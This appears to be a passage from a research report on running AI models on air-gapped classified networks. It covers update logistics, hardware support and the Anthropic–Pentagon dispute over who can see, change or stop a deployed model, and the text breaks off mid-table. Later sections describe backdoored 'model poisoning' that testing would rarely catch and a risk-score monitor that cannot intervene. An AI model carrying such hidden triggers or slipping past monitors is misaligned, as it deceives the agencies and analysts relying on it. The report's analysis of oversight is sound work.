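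For frequent transfers, an organization can install a data diode, the one-way device that RAND recommends for its most secure data centers. A typical diode has a light source on the connected side and a light sensor on the isolated side, with an optical fiber between them. There is no light source on the isolated side, so nobody can send secrets back through it. The isolated side also can't ask for a missing piece again. The sender has to repeat the data or add spare information from which software can rebuild lost pieces, and a checksum then confirms that the file is complete. Over a diode that transfers 1 gigabit per second, the 1.05-terabyte model from the Los Alamos example would take about two hours and twenty minutes:

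1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,400 seconds

Inspectors can learn more from software than from a model's weights. A scanner can recognize known malicious code, or find a program hidden in a file that should contain only data. But it can't determine from a trillion weights how a model will behave, or whether somebody trained it to give false answers when a certain phrase appears in a question. A site can reject weights in file formats that can contain programs, and it can test the model's answers, but beyond that it has to trust the developer.

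Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last changed in April 2026, allow Gemini only on air-gapped systems that Google operates and prohibit customers from downloading any part of it. A customer that operates its own system can install Google's software updates but not Gemini. An agency that wanted Gemini for classified work would probably need people with security clearances working for Google to bring in each new version.

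### How often updates come and what goes wrong

In Google's numbering, version 1.15.3 is the third patch to minor version 1.15. Patches mostly fix faults, while minor versions also add features. According to Google Cloud's *Upgrade API overview*, each organization on the system can schedule patches and minor versions separately.

In mid-2025, Google released patches about once a month. Version 1.14.4 came out on 23 May (Google Cloud, 2025), and 1.14.7 followed 91 days later (Google Cloud, 2025). The pace slowed for at least part of 2026, with 52 days between the release of 1.15.2 on 26 January and that of 1.15.3 (Google Cloud, 2026). Google also keeps patching older versions for customers who haven't upgraded, and it announced 1.13.15 in February 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026).

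Between releases, Google Cloud issues hotfixes, which are smaller repairs to a particular version. *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.15.1 hotfixes* lists hotfixes numbered up to 17, and *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.14.3 hotfixes* lists them up to 18. One of the 1.14.3 hotfixes repaired a program that deleted storage volumes while they were offline, which could destroy data. Staff also have to track which hotfixes they have brought in. According to *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.1 hotfixes*, the hotfixes for that version are not cumulative, so someone who brings in only the third doesn't get the repairs in the first two.

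Google recently made it easier to carry updates into air-gapped systems. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 hotfixes* describes a mode that downloads only the files that have changed since the main release. This probably won't help much with a new model, because training usually changes nearly all of the weights.

The upgrades themselves also have faults, and Google's notes list some serious ones.

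| Version | Date of release | Documented fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9.0 | January 2023 | When staff upgraded to 1.10, a central control program might not start |
| 1.14.6 | July 2025 | Upgrades got stuck, and some virtual machines got stuck while starting |
| 1.13.12 | August 2025 | Machines couldn't start from the new operating system because they didn't recognize its signature |
| 1.14.12 | Not given | Machines lost the passphrase for their encrypted disks and didn't restart |
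| 1.15.3 | March 2026 | Upgrading from 1.14.12 could install an older operating system unless staff loaded the hotfixes first |
| 1.16.1 | Not given | A program that manages GPUs couldn't load its software during the upgrade |
| 1.16.2 | July 2026 | Configuration errors appeared during upgrades from 1.15.2 or later |

Upgrade problems go back at least to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.9.0 release notes* (2023). Some are less serious than they sound. A stuck upgrade, which Google Cloud (2025) reported for 1.14.6, may only take up some staff time. A lost passphrase was worse because staff had to set up each affected machine again by hand, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.14.12 hotfixes*. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.15.3 hotfixes* describes a similar fault, in which missing disk keys kept machines from starting.

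Google doesn't publish how many customers had these problems. The list also isn't evidence that Google's cloud is less reliable than Amazon's or Microsoft's classified regions, because neither company publishes comparable notes.

A failed upgrade is harder to fix at an isolated site than at a connected one because Google's engineers can't log in from outside. Staff may have to describe the fault without revealing secrets, then wait for someone to bring in a fix. The instructions also have to come in with the update. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* (2026) reports that an earlier release shipped with outdated documentation and that help pages on the system's own console returned an error.

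### What happens when no update arrives

A system that misses security patches keeps working as before, so its users may notice nothing. But the number of known vulnerabilities grows, and attackers can use the supplier's public notes to find them. Anyone already on the classified network could then try to exploit them. Google Cloud (2026) lists 50 vulnerabilities fixed in version 1.15.3. At least 23 of these also appear in the notes for 1.15.2, so a site that skipped only 1.15.3 would have missed fewer than 50 fixes.

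The software that serves models and the drivers that let a computer control its hardware can last much longer. An old version can keep running an old model on the same GPUs for as long as the hardware works. Problems begin when operators want a new model or have to buy newer chips. For instance, Google's 1.16.2 hotfix updated the software that serves Gemini and added support for servers with Nvidia's B300 processors. Without that update, a site might have been unable to use those servers for AI.

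Under Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy*, Google supports each minor version for one year from its release date, regardless of when a customer installs it. It wants customers to install each one within 60 days of release and allows up to 120. A site that takes all 120 days has 245 days of support left.

The product's components can be even older. Version 1.16.2 uses version 1.32 of an underlying Google program, while Google Cloud listed only 1.34 to 1.36 as fully supported in late August 2026. Google may patch 1.32 separately for isolated customers, since its July notes for 1.16.2 mention new security patches for it.

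A model that wrote good summaries last year will write equally good ones today, and retrieval can give it this morning's reports. But what it learned in training becomes outdated, and it falls behind newer models. Writing for Google, Sambi (2026) said in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that the company's air-gapped cloud already supported Gemini Flash models. Google names Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came out in 2025, in its hotfixes for versions 1.14.12 and 1.15.3. The hotfixes added an entry to the billing software, so isolated sites needed an update before Google could charge them for the model.

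Replacing a model can create work elsewhere. If a site changes the embedding model it uses for retrieval, it can no longer use the old lists of numbers, because the new model gives the same passage a different list. The site has to process its whole library again, which was ten million passages in the earlier example.

A certificate is a small signed file that confirms the identity of a machine or program. It expires on a known date, after which other machines stop accepting it. *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.13.12 release notes* (2025) list an expired certificate in the storage system, which NetApp makes. NetApp's *StorageGrid load balancer endpoint certificate expired or about to expire* warns that users can't reach their data when this happens. The data is undamaged, but an AI service that needs it can suddenly stop working. Google later fixed a fault in version 1.15.3 that kept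 the same kind of certificate from renewing automatically.

Google signs its releases with a release key, and each isolated system checks updates using a root certificate that confirms the key is genuine. Google Cloud's *Rotate package validation certificate* tells customers to replace this certificate periodically. If it expires before it is replaced, the system may reject the update that contains the new one.

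A root certificate in older copies of management software from Cambium Networks, a wireless equipment maker, expired on 17 April 2026. Upgrades could then fail the signature check, according to the company's *cnMaestro On-Premises OVA and Package Upgrade Root CA Update*. Customers had to run a repair script before they could upgrade.

Replacing a key too early can also block upgrades. According to GitHub's *Rotating the signing key for upgrade packages*, this happens to customers who change the key on the company's self-hosted product before reaching version 3.14, because the change removes the old key. Staff at an air-gapped site also have to carry in the script that makes the change. It is safer for a system to accept both the old and new certificates for a while, and Google's 1.16.2 hotfix added support for several root certificates at once.

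Licenses can expire as well. When a subscription ends, Google's terms require the customer to stop using the software and delete all copies of it, along with Google's models. An isolated system can't contact Google to check whether a subscription is still valid, so Google has to rely on the contract or on an expiry date built into the software.

### Whether to install or wait

Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*, a sales document, claims that the system is "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". That may be true of its network connections, but a site that wants continued support needs regular software updates. Google's contract is even stricter than its support policy, requiring customers who operate their own systems to install every release within 30 days of notice. Google accepts no liability for harm caused by missing one. It is unclear how this rule fits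 with the policy's 120-day limit for minor versions.

The case for waiting is that other customers may find the faults first. A site that upgraded from 1.14.12 to 1.15.3 after Google had published its warning could load the hotfixes and avoid ending up with an older operating system. An early adopter might have had to discover the problem. But waiting doesn't reduce the number of minor upgrades, because Google lets customers skip patches but not minor versions. A site that is three minor versions behind has to install all three in order. If each had a 5% chance of a serious fault, the chance of at least one would be:

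1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The chance that one of the upgrades causes a fault is the same whether staff spread them over a year or install them all in one weekend, but after a single weekend the cause would be harder to find. Skipping patches reduces the number of upgrades but leaves known vulnerabilities open for longer.

Tampering is a stronger reason for caution than ordinary faults, because a malicious update can carry an attacker's code across the air gap. The code would have trouble sending secrets out, but it could damage files or change a model's answers. Known vulnerabilities are a more common danger, though exploiting them requires an attacker who is already on the network. That is plausible on a network with thousands of users, so leaving vulnerabilities unpatched for months because of a possible supplier attack seems to add more risk than it removes.

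A site can reduce both risks by installing each update on a few test machines first. Urgent security fixes might stay there for days and a new model for weeks, because a model can pass every signature check and still be worse at the agency's work than the old one. Certificates, however, expire on fixed dates, so staff have to plan their replacement well in advance.

Spare equipment makes updates much easier. Microsoft has three Secret regions and could upgrade one while the other two keep running, although it hasn't disclosed whether it does. Los Alamos has only one Venado. It could try a new model on some of the machine's GPUs, but if an upgrade to software that the whole machine depends on failed, scientists at all three weapons laboratories could lose access to o3 until someone fixed the problem.

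## Power, parts and people that an isolated system still needs

An air gap stops only network traffic, so an isolated AI system still depends on utilities for electricity, chip companies for processors, and its builder for many of the people who repair it. It would have to shut down within minutes if it lost its cooling, but it could probably run for a year without spare parts.

The nuclear weapons laboratories publish more about this support than Microsoft or Amazon do, because companies bidding to build a supercomputer need to know what the laboratory wants. The most detailed source is Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024), written for the machine now called Mission. Many of its terms were negotiable requests, and Venado's contract may differ.

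The table lists the main kinds of outside support, starting with the ones whose loss users would notice soonest.

| Support | Who supplies it | Usual reserve | When users would notice its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | The site's own staff, with water and power from utilities | Backup pumps | Within minutes |
| Electricity | Utilities | Batteries for minutes; at many commercial data centers, generator fuel for a day or more | At once, or when the fuel runs out |
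| Cleared operators | The agency, its contractors or the cloud company | Colleagues on other shifts | Within days |
| Spare parts and technicians | The machine's builder | One or two weeks of parts, plus a few spare computers | After weeks, then gradually |
| Replacement machines | Chip companies and supercomputer builders | None; a laboratory orders years ahead | After years |

### Electricity and cooling

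Los Alamos keeps six supercomputers in one 44,000-square-foot room and has cleared space for two more. Grider, the laboratory's computing director, told Vox he had never expected to spend so much of his time "thinking about power and water".

Mission, including its storage, may draw up to 20 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 16,000 American homes. Its hourly average has to stay within a 2-megawatt band agreed at least two hours in advance. The notice presumably gives the power supplier time to prepare, since starting or stopping a large simulation can change the machine's consumption by several megawatts.

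The laboratory requires Mission to tolerate brief disturbances in its power supply. It also wants the builder to pay for damage from foreseeable problems such as brownouts, voltage spikes and cooling failures. For longer outages, it asks that the whole machine be ready for work within 30 minutes of a restart.

Commercial data centers commonly have batteries that last until diesel generators start. It is unclear whether Los Alamos has enough generators to run its supercomputers, and how much fuel it stores. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per liter, so running Mission at full power would take:

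20,000 kilowatts ÷ 4 kilowatt-hours per liter = 5,000 liters per hour

That is 120,000 liters a day, or about four large tanker trucks. A site that ran only its AI model could make its fuel last much longer. In the earlier example, 16 copies of a large model occupied 256 of Venado's superchips. At about 1 kilowatt each, those superchips would need roughly 1,500 liters a day, plus fuel for storage and cooling.

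Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat. Los Alamos is at 7,500 feet, where air is about a fifth thinner than at sea level and carries away less heat, and the laboratory allows air to remove no more than 3 megawatts of Mission's heat. Water has to remove the rest. It arrives at 80.6°F (27°C), at up to 9,600 gallons per minute, or about 606 kilograms per second. If the water carried all 20 megawatts, it would warm by:

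20,000 kilowatts ÷ (606 kilograms per second × 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per °C) ≈ 8°C

The water circulates through the building and needs cooling before each pass. If the cooling failed while the pumps and computers kept running, each pass would warm the water by about another 8°C. The laboratory therefore wants temperature and flow alarms that protect the machine automatically.

The circulating water is reused, but sites often cool it by evaporating other water. Removing 20 megawatts of heat by evaporation alone would take about 720,000 liters a day. Vox reports that critics of a newly adopted plan to expand Los Alamos, which includes another supercomputing complex, say federal officials haven't properly considered its electricity and water use.

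### Operators with clearances

Staff have to respond to alarms, restart failed software and manage accounts day and night. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which requires at least five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. Without staff, the model would keep running until something broke, which might take days on a large machine.

An isolated site can't easily hire replacement staff. Only people with a Q clearance, the Energy Department's highest, may enter the area containing Mission's room unescorted, and a clearance usually takes months to get. Engineers in another city can't log in to help unless they are on the same classified network.

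Some of the staff come from the builder. Los Alamos National Laboratory asked bidders for its Mission supercomputer to price four software specialists, two for the system and two for its applications. Each would work on Mission for four years and would need a Q clearance. The laboratory had not committed to hiring them.

It also asked for prices on two kinds of repair service. Under the first, the builder's technicians are on call at all hours and arrive within four hours. They would have to live near Los Alamos, which is about 45 minutes from Santa Fe, and already have clearances or escorts. Under the second, the technicians work nine hours a day on weekdays, and the builder trains the laboratory's own staff to do repairs at other times. The second would make the laboratory less dependent on the builder, because laboratory staff would be responsible for repairs during 123 of the week's 168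 hours. The laboratory's choice is not known.

### Spare parts for two weeks

A large computer always has some broken parts. Los Alamos National Laboratory wants the builder to keep enough spares at the laboratory for two weeks of normal repairs without a delivery. The builder bases the size of the stock on its own estimates of how often each part will fail, and must add spares for free if parts fail more often than estimated.

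The builder must also store complete spare nodes (the individual computers that make up a supercomputer), equal to at least 1% of the nodes in the machine. Technicians test spares and suspect parts on a small separate system. They may not put a failed part back into the main machine to see whether the fault was temporary, because the part might interrupt someone's work again.

Two weeks is a fairly generous stock by the laboratories' standards. In 2020, when they were buying ordinary computer clusters for all three weapons sites, a bidder noticed that the draft contract required enough spares for one week in one paragraph and for ten days in another. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Request for Proposals B640169* (2020) confirmed that the requirement was one week.

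Los Alamos received a cluster for secure work under this program on 3 October 2022. Five semi-trailers delivered the system, which included 11 cabinets of processors weighing eight tons each, along with spare parts and a cabinet of spare nodes. Installation took six days, and administrators began starting up the system on the seventh, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2023).

The builder can keep stocks of spare parts small because it expects to send more soon. If many components of one type start to fail, it can also replace the rest before they do. A site without deliveries would lose both advantages.

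### How security rules change a repair

When a drive fails in an ordinary commercial data center, software reports the fault to the manufacturer, a technician swaps the drive, and the manufacturer takes the old one back to repair it or find out what went wrong. On a classified machine, the manufacturer can't connect to the machine, the technician may see secrets, and the old drive may contain them.

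The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of security rules covers such repairs. Technicians who work on a classified system need clearances for the most sensitive information it holds, including any restricted programs, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Maintenance Personnel*. myctrl.tools' *Maintenance Personnel* lists a rule for Impact Level 6 that technicians must also be US citizens.

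The catalog also requires a cleared employee to escort and supervise any technician without a clearance. FedRAMP, the federal program that reviews cloud services, requires the escort to have the technical skill for the job. An escort without that skill might not notice a technician copying data. Before the work starts, according to Open Security Architecture, staff must erase the machine's temporary memory and remove or disconnect every part that stores data permanently. If they can't, they need another safeguard. For a supercomputer, these steps could turn a ten-minute repair into a long interruption, so employing someone with a clearance is usually easier.

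The weapons laboratories apply their own versions of these rules. At Los Alamos, US citizens without clearances may help install Mission if the builder pays for escorts, but its permanent support staff need clearances. The difference makes sense because a new machine contains no secrets yet. For the 2020 clusters, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected repair technicians to need only the standard badge for uncleared visitors. The laboratory's rules for subcontractors still require vendor employees to have written authorization before using a classified computer.

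Drives are an obvious danger, but other parts can also retain data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told bidders that motherboards, network cards and storage controllers might count as permanent storage. The small management computer built into each server, which can hold passwords, might also count. The laboratory said ordinary memory modules, which lose their contents without power, were "not an issue".

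Before a laboratory sends back a part that might hold data, the builder must supply a statement of volatility, which describes what the part can store and whether the data survives without power. If the builder also explains how to erase the part, security staff may approve its return. The laboratories prefer to return as many parts as they can. When Mission is retired, however, its drives must be destroyed or handed over to the laboratory. On a machine that runs a commercial model, this also protects the model's developer, because a discarded drive could contain the model's weights.

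Keeping failed parts makes a site more dependent on new deliveries, since nobody outside can repair those parts and send them back. It also gives manufacturers fewer chances to learn why parts fail.

Under the catalog, an organization may allow remote diagnosis if staff approve and monitor each session, use strong authentication, keep records and disconnect afterwards, according to STIGViewer's *Nonlocal Maintenance*. A cleared technician at another site on the same classified network could run such a session. The manufacturer's engineers can't do so from their own offices because they have no connection to the network.

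A supplier's experts can still give advice remotely. Los Alamos National Laboratory requires the builder of its Mission supercomputer to make experts available by telephone and email, and wants to talk directly to the companies that make the processors and network equipment. It also wants a searchable, downloadable record of hardware and software problems. Staff could carry a copy into the isolated system but would have to keep it up to date.

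### New machines and Amazon's $50 billion

Supercomputers, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, used to last about five or six years. The average is now three to five years, according to Vox. A room has limited space and power, and after a few years a laboratory can get much more work out of both by installing newer chips, even if the old parts still work. Venado went into service in 2024, so that range would mean retirement between 2027 and 2029.

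The Energy Department described Crossroads, the machine that Mission will replace, as "nearing the end of its useful lifetime", according to Data Center Dynamics' *DOE and National Nuclear Security Administration details upcoming ATS-5 supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory circulated a draft specification for Mission in September 2023, invited bids a year later and planned to accept the finished machine in August or September 2027. Regular classified service is now planned for March 2028, three and a half years after the invitation to bid. A machine with a useful life of three to five years therefore needs a successor on order almost as soon as it starts work.

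Support contracts follow a similar cycle. Los Alamos asked for four years of maintenance on Mission, including the warranty, and for separate prices to extend it. A machine can stay in use after its support contract ends, but only as long as someone still supplies parts for it.

Amazon announced a $50 billion plan for its government regions on 24 November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). The planned 1.3 gigawatts are 65 times Mission's maximum power. The full $50 billion works out to about $38 million per megawatt.

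Construction was due to start in 2026, so much of this capacity probably isn't running yet. Amazon said the new data centers would have both Nvidia hardware and Amazon's own Trainium AI chips. That would give classified users a second source of processors if Nvidia couldn't deliver enough, but both companies depend on outside manufacturers, mainly Taiwan's TSMC.

Amazon hasn't said how it will divide the new capacity between its classified regions and GovCloud. If the classified regions got a third, they would have more than 400 megawatts, enough to power about 21 machines of Mission's size.

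Large shared regions also shift the job of arranging outside support from customers to the cloud provider. Defense contractors have long built and maintained their own computers for classified projects. An Amazon executive told Washington Technology that the company's Secret Cloud for Industry is supposed to cut the time it takes to set up a classified environment from months to days. Amazon can offer that speed only while it has unused computers in the region. Its customers rely on Amazon's stock of spare parts instead of keeping their own.

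### How long a system could run alone

An isolated system may be able to run a model for a long time, partly because the weights don't deteriorate with use and inference needs no connection to the developer. The drives that hold the weights can fail, but staff can keep several copies.

An AI service can also tolerate broken hardware better than a large physics simulation. A simulation that uses every node may stop when a single one fails. Los Alamos National Laboratory considered it acceptable for a job using all of Mission to average little more than 24 hours between interruptions. In the earlier example, each copy of a language model needed only 16 GPUs. If one GPU fails, the other copies keep running, and staff can restart the affected copy on different GPUs.

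The argument against long endurance is that the model depends on much more than its GPUs. Even with full support from the builder, the laboratory was prepared to accept almost one interruption a month across all of Mission. It counts an interruption when more than 1% of the computing capacity is unavailable or when users lose a shared system such as storage. Someone has to fix each interruption, often with a new part. If the experienced staff have left, a minor fault can last for weeks. Certificates would also expire, and security patches would stop arriving.

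How long the system lasts therefore depends on which support stops. If the power fails and no fuel arrives, it may run for only hours or days. If the power stays on and staff keep coming to work but deliveries of parts stop, most of its processors should keep working for a long time.

### A year without spare parts

Meta, which owns Facebook, has published figures that allow a rough estimate. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it described 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which have the same Hopper design as Venado's. Meta blamed 148 interruptions on faulty GPUs and another 72 on the memory attached to them. For a full year, that gives:

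(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

Assume that Venado's 2,560 GPUs fail at the same rate, that every failure is permanent and that no replacements arrive. The number still working after a year would be:

2,560 × 0.91 ≈ 2,330

That is enough for 145 copies of the 16-GPU model, down from 160 at the start. If Venado had spares on the scale required for Mission, it would begin with about nine GPUs in its two-week stock and 26 in spare nodes. At about 230 failures a year, these would last about eight weeks and raise the final figure to 92%.

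But a server usually holds several GPUs, and one failed GPU can make the others unusable. The next table shows the effect if staff never combine working parts from broken servers.

| Time without spares | One GPU lost per failure | Whole server of four lost | Whole server of eight lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 91% | 69% | 47% |
| 3 years | 75% | 32% | 10% |
| 5 years | 62% | 15% | 2% |

If the design allows it, skilled technicians could keep the system much closer to the figures in the first column by taking working parts from broken servers. Having them on site could therefore be more useful than a large stock of spares.

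The 9% rate probably overstates permanent failures, because some of Meta's interruptions may have ended after a restart, and training usually strains chips more than answering questions does. But the rate may rise as chips age, and the estimate leaves out drives, network switches, power supplies and pumps. A broken pump could stop thousands of working GPUs at once. The estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to how many chips would survive, but it probably overstates how long the whole system would keep running.

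Los Alamos National Laboratory wants Mission's builder to pull out cables, switch off subsystems and install parts known to be bad before the machine leaves the factory, to show that it can cope. These tests measure how it handles individual faults over a short time. It is unclear whether any operator of a classified AI system has tried to run one for months without deliveries.

In 2010, federal auditors found that the nuclear weapons laboratories had not fully implemented disaster recovery plans for their supercomputers and so couldn't be confident of recovering vital information, according to Route Fifty's *Supercomputers guarding nuclear arsenal lack disaster plan, study finds* (2010). The laboratories have replaced their machines since then and may well have improved their plans. But to recover an AI model after a fire or flood, they would also need surviving copies of the weights and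 the software to serve them, and enough working GPUs at another site cleared for nuclear secrets.

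## Who can see, change or stop a model behind the air gap

An isolated model can keep answering questions for months without help from its developer. The developer's remaining control over such a model became an issue in court in March 2026, after the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed. Officials claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic responded with sworn statements about how Claude runs on the department's systems. These statements are the best public evidence on who controls a model behind an air gap.

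### What Anthropic said under oath

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote in a March declaration that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch,'" according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch is a way to turn it off remotely. Ramasamy added that Anthropic's employees can't log into a department system to make changes.

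Ramasamy gave more detail in a later declaration, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites throughout her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He says Anthropic only supplies the model, either to the department or to its main contractor. After that, he says, the company can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what users type.

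Anthropic also can't patch a model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. The cloud companies and the department test each new model before approving it. Their testers give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baseline results and people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback.

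Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The safeguards in Anthropic's commercial service can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, but the Claude Gov monitor can't intervene. Anthropic can't read the monitor's scores, and it is unclear who can.

In April, Anthropic made the same argument to a federal appeals court in Washington, saying it had no visibility into its deployed technology, no technical ability to control it and no kill switch, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. torre.news' *Anthropic issues military AI ‘kill switch’ warning* quotes Anthropic's statement in the filing that staff can't log in "to modify or disable a running model".

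### The government's claim of an operational veto

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took the opposite position in a memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war if it thought the military had crossed one of its "redlines". These prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Michael wrote that by insisting on such limits, Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto". He also feared that Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, which can't happen to a static model.

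Judge Lin's order describes the evidence for these claims. In a declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a redline. He also said an Anthropic executive had asked one of the department's software suppliers questions that challenged the use of Claude in an operation. Government lawyers added that Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025.

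None of this shows that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, an officer who went ahead without calling would have broken the contract, but Claude would have kept working. The reason for the executive's concern is unknown, and Michael named no step Anthropic took to stop the operation. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the operation. The CDC was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped solve the problem once it found out.

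The government changed its argument. On 17 March Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

### What the courts found

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She wrote that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access" and that its technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

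Lin based this finding on the government's failure to offer evidence against Ramasamy's account, not on an independent expert's examination of the machines. The finding is still much stronger evidence than an ordinary company announcement, because Ramasamy swore to his account and the department had its own engineers, access to the systems and a strong reason to prove him wrong. The department said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious intrusions, but it didn't claim to have found any.

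On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority focused on how Anthropic trains Claude. The majority reasoned that a supplier "manipulates" a product if it trains a model to refuse certain tasks, even with good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation.

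The two rulings don't contradict each other about the technology. Anthropic can't reach a model after delivery, but it decides beforehand what the model will refuse to do. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might use this power to block national security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

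The second ruling may not stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

### Stopping a model and withholding the next one

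A developer can refuse to deliver its next model even if it has no connection to the air-gapped system. The old model would keep running, which would give the department time to find another supplier. But at the earlier estimate of one release every 60 days, its users would be three releases behind after six months. If a developer could shut down a running model, an analyst might lose it halfway through an urgent task.

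A developer could also deliver a new model with harmful behavior hidden in it, which the government's lawyers called "model poisoning". This is technically possible, because inspectors can't tell from the weights how a model will behave. Suppose a developer trained a model to give false answers to one realistic prompt in a million. If testers tried 10,000 such prompts, their chance of triggering at least one false answer would be:

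1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Lin noted that the department had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a change of this kind. The department might reasonably have argued that they could, but the same argument applies to OpenAI, Google and every other developer. Lin made a similar point, writing that many defense suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The department also decides when to install a new model, so it can keep the old one while it investigates.

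Anthropic might be able to stop a running model indirectly, through the companies that host it. Its usage policy binds those companies, so if Anthropic believed that one of them had broken the policy, it could perhaps end that company's contract and demand that the company stop offering Claude. The host and the department would then have to decide whether to comply. No public record shows that Anthropic has tried this or that its contracts would allow it.

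### What a developer loses when it can't see use

On a classified network, the model's developer can't watch for misuse or faults, or close accounts, so only the government can do this work.

Looking for misuse takes a lot of staff time. Suppose 10,000 people on a classified network each send 20 prompts a day, and a monitor gives one prompt in 1,000 a high risk score. Cleared reviewers would have 200 prompts a day to check, which would take ten hours at three minutes each. If the agency doesn't assign anyone to this job, an employee who used the model to search for secrets to sell might go unnoticed, and Anthropic couldn't warn the agency.

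Faults are also harder to find. The CDC's staff could show Anthropic which prompts Claude had refused, but an intelligence analyst might not be able to repeat either the prompt or the answer outside the classified network. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, so the department could ask Anthropic's cleared employees to look at a problem. But those employees couldn't pass the secret details to uncleared colleagues who train the next model. If a fault first appears on the public service, Anthropic can warn its classified customers but can't repair their copies.

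The air gap weakens the enforcement of usage policies most. Ramasamy described Anthropic's usage policy for the department as a purely contractual limit that the company can't enforce through technology. By January 2026 this policy permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited the two redline uses. If an agency used Claude to search millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from an official, a contractor or a journalist. Anthropic can ask its partners how they use Claude, but Michael cited one such question as evidence against the company.

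Refusals that Anthropic has trained into Claude cross the air gap because they are part of the weights. They are a crude way to enforce a policy, since the model has no information about a request beyond its input. An analyst might ask for a summary of 500 messages without mentioning who wrote them. The input would not show that a hundred colleagues had sent similar requests that morning, or that together they were watching a whole city.

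### OpenAI's terms for classified work

OpenAI signed its own contract for classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. *Our agreement with the Department of War* explained how OpenAI intended to enforce its limits. The company would supply models only through the cloud, run its own "safety stack" (the filters and other checks around a model), and keep employees with security clearances "in the loop". It also refused to provide models with their guardrails off.

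OpenAI's Pentagon contract has three red lines, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. They cover mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's. CDO Magazine reported that intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate contract.

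OpenAI argued that these terms offered better guarantees than Anthropic's original contract. In principle, it has a point, because Anthropic has two prohibitions and no way to check whether anyone obeys them, while OpenAI says it will have both software and people in place. An air gap allows both, since filters can run beside the model inside a classified region and cleared employees can work there. But those employees would have to carry in every improvement to the filters, and they couldn't send examples of misuse back to OpenAI's offices.

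The arrangement's practical effect is uncertain. It isn't clear how many of OpenAI's people work on classified networks, whether they can read prompts, or whether they can block a request or only report it. Outsiders also can't compare the whole contract with OpenAI's description because parts of it are redacted.

Restricting the model to the cloud is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. It keeps the model off "edge" devices such as drones, which often have to operate without a connection. But a model in a data center could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a military network. OpenAI relies on its filters, the contract and existing law to prevent that.

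OpenAI's redlines may also conflict with Hegseth's January strategy memo, which requires every AI contract to allow "any lawful use". It is unclear which rule applies to a use that is lawful but crosses a redline. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, but his doubt is reasonable as long as nobody outside can check how the system works.

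### Who holds each power

The table shows who can control an AI model on the Defense Department's classified systems. "Documented" means a court treated the point as undisputed or official records show it. "Claimed" means the only source is a company with an interest in the answer. Where the answer is unknown, the table gives a best guess if there is a basis for one.

| Power | Developer: Anthropic | Developer: OpenAI | Cloud company | Government operator | User |
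|---|---|---|---|---|---|
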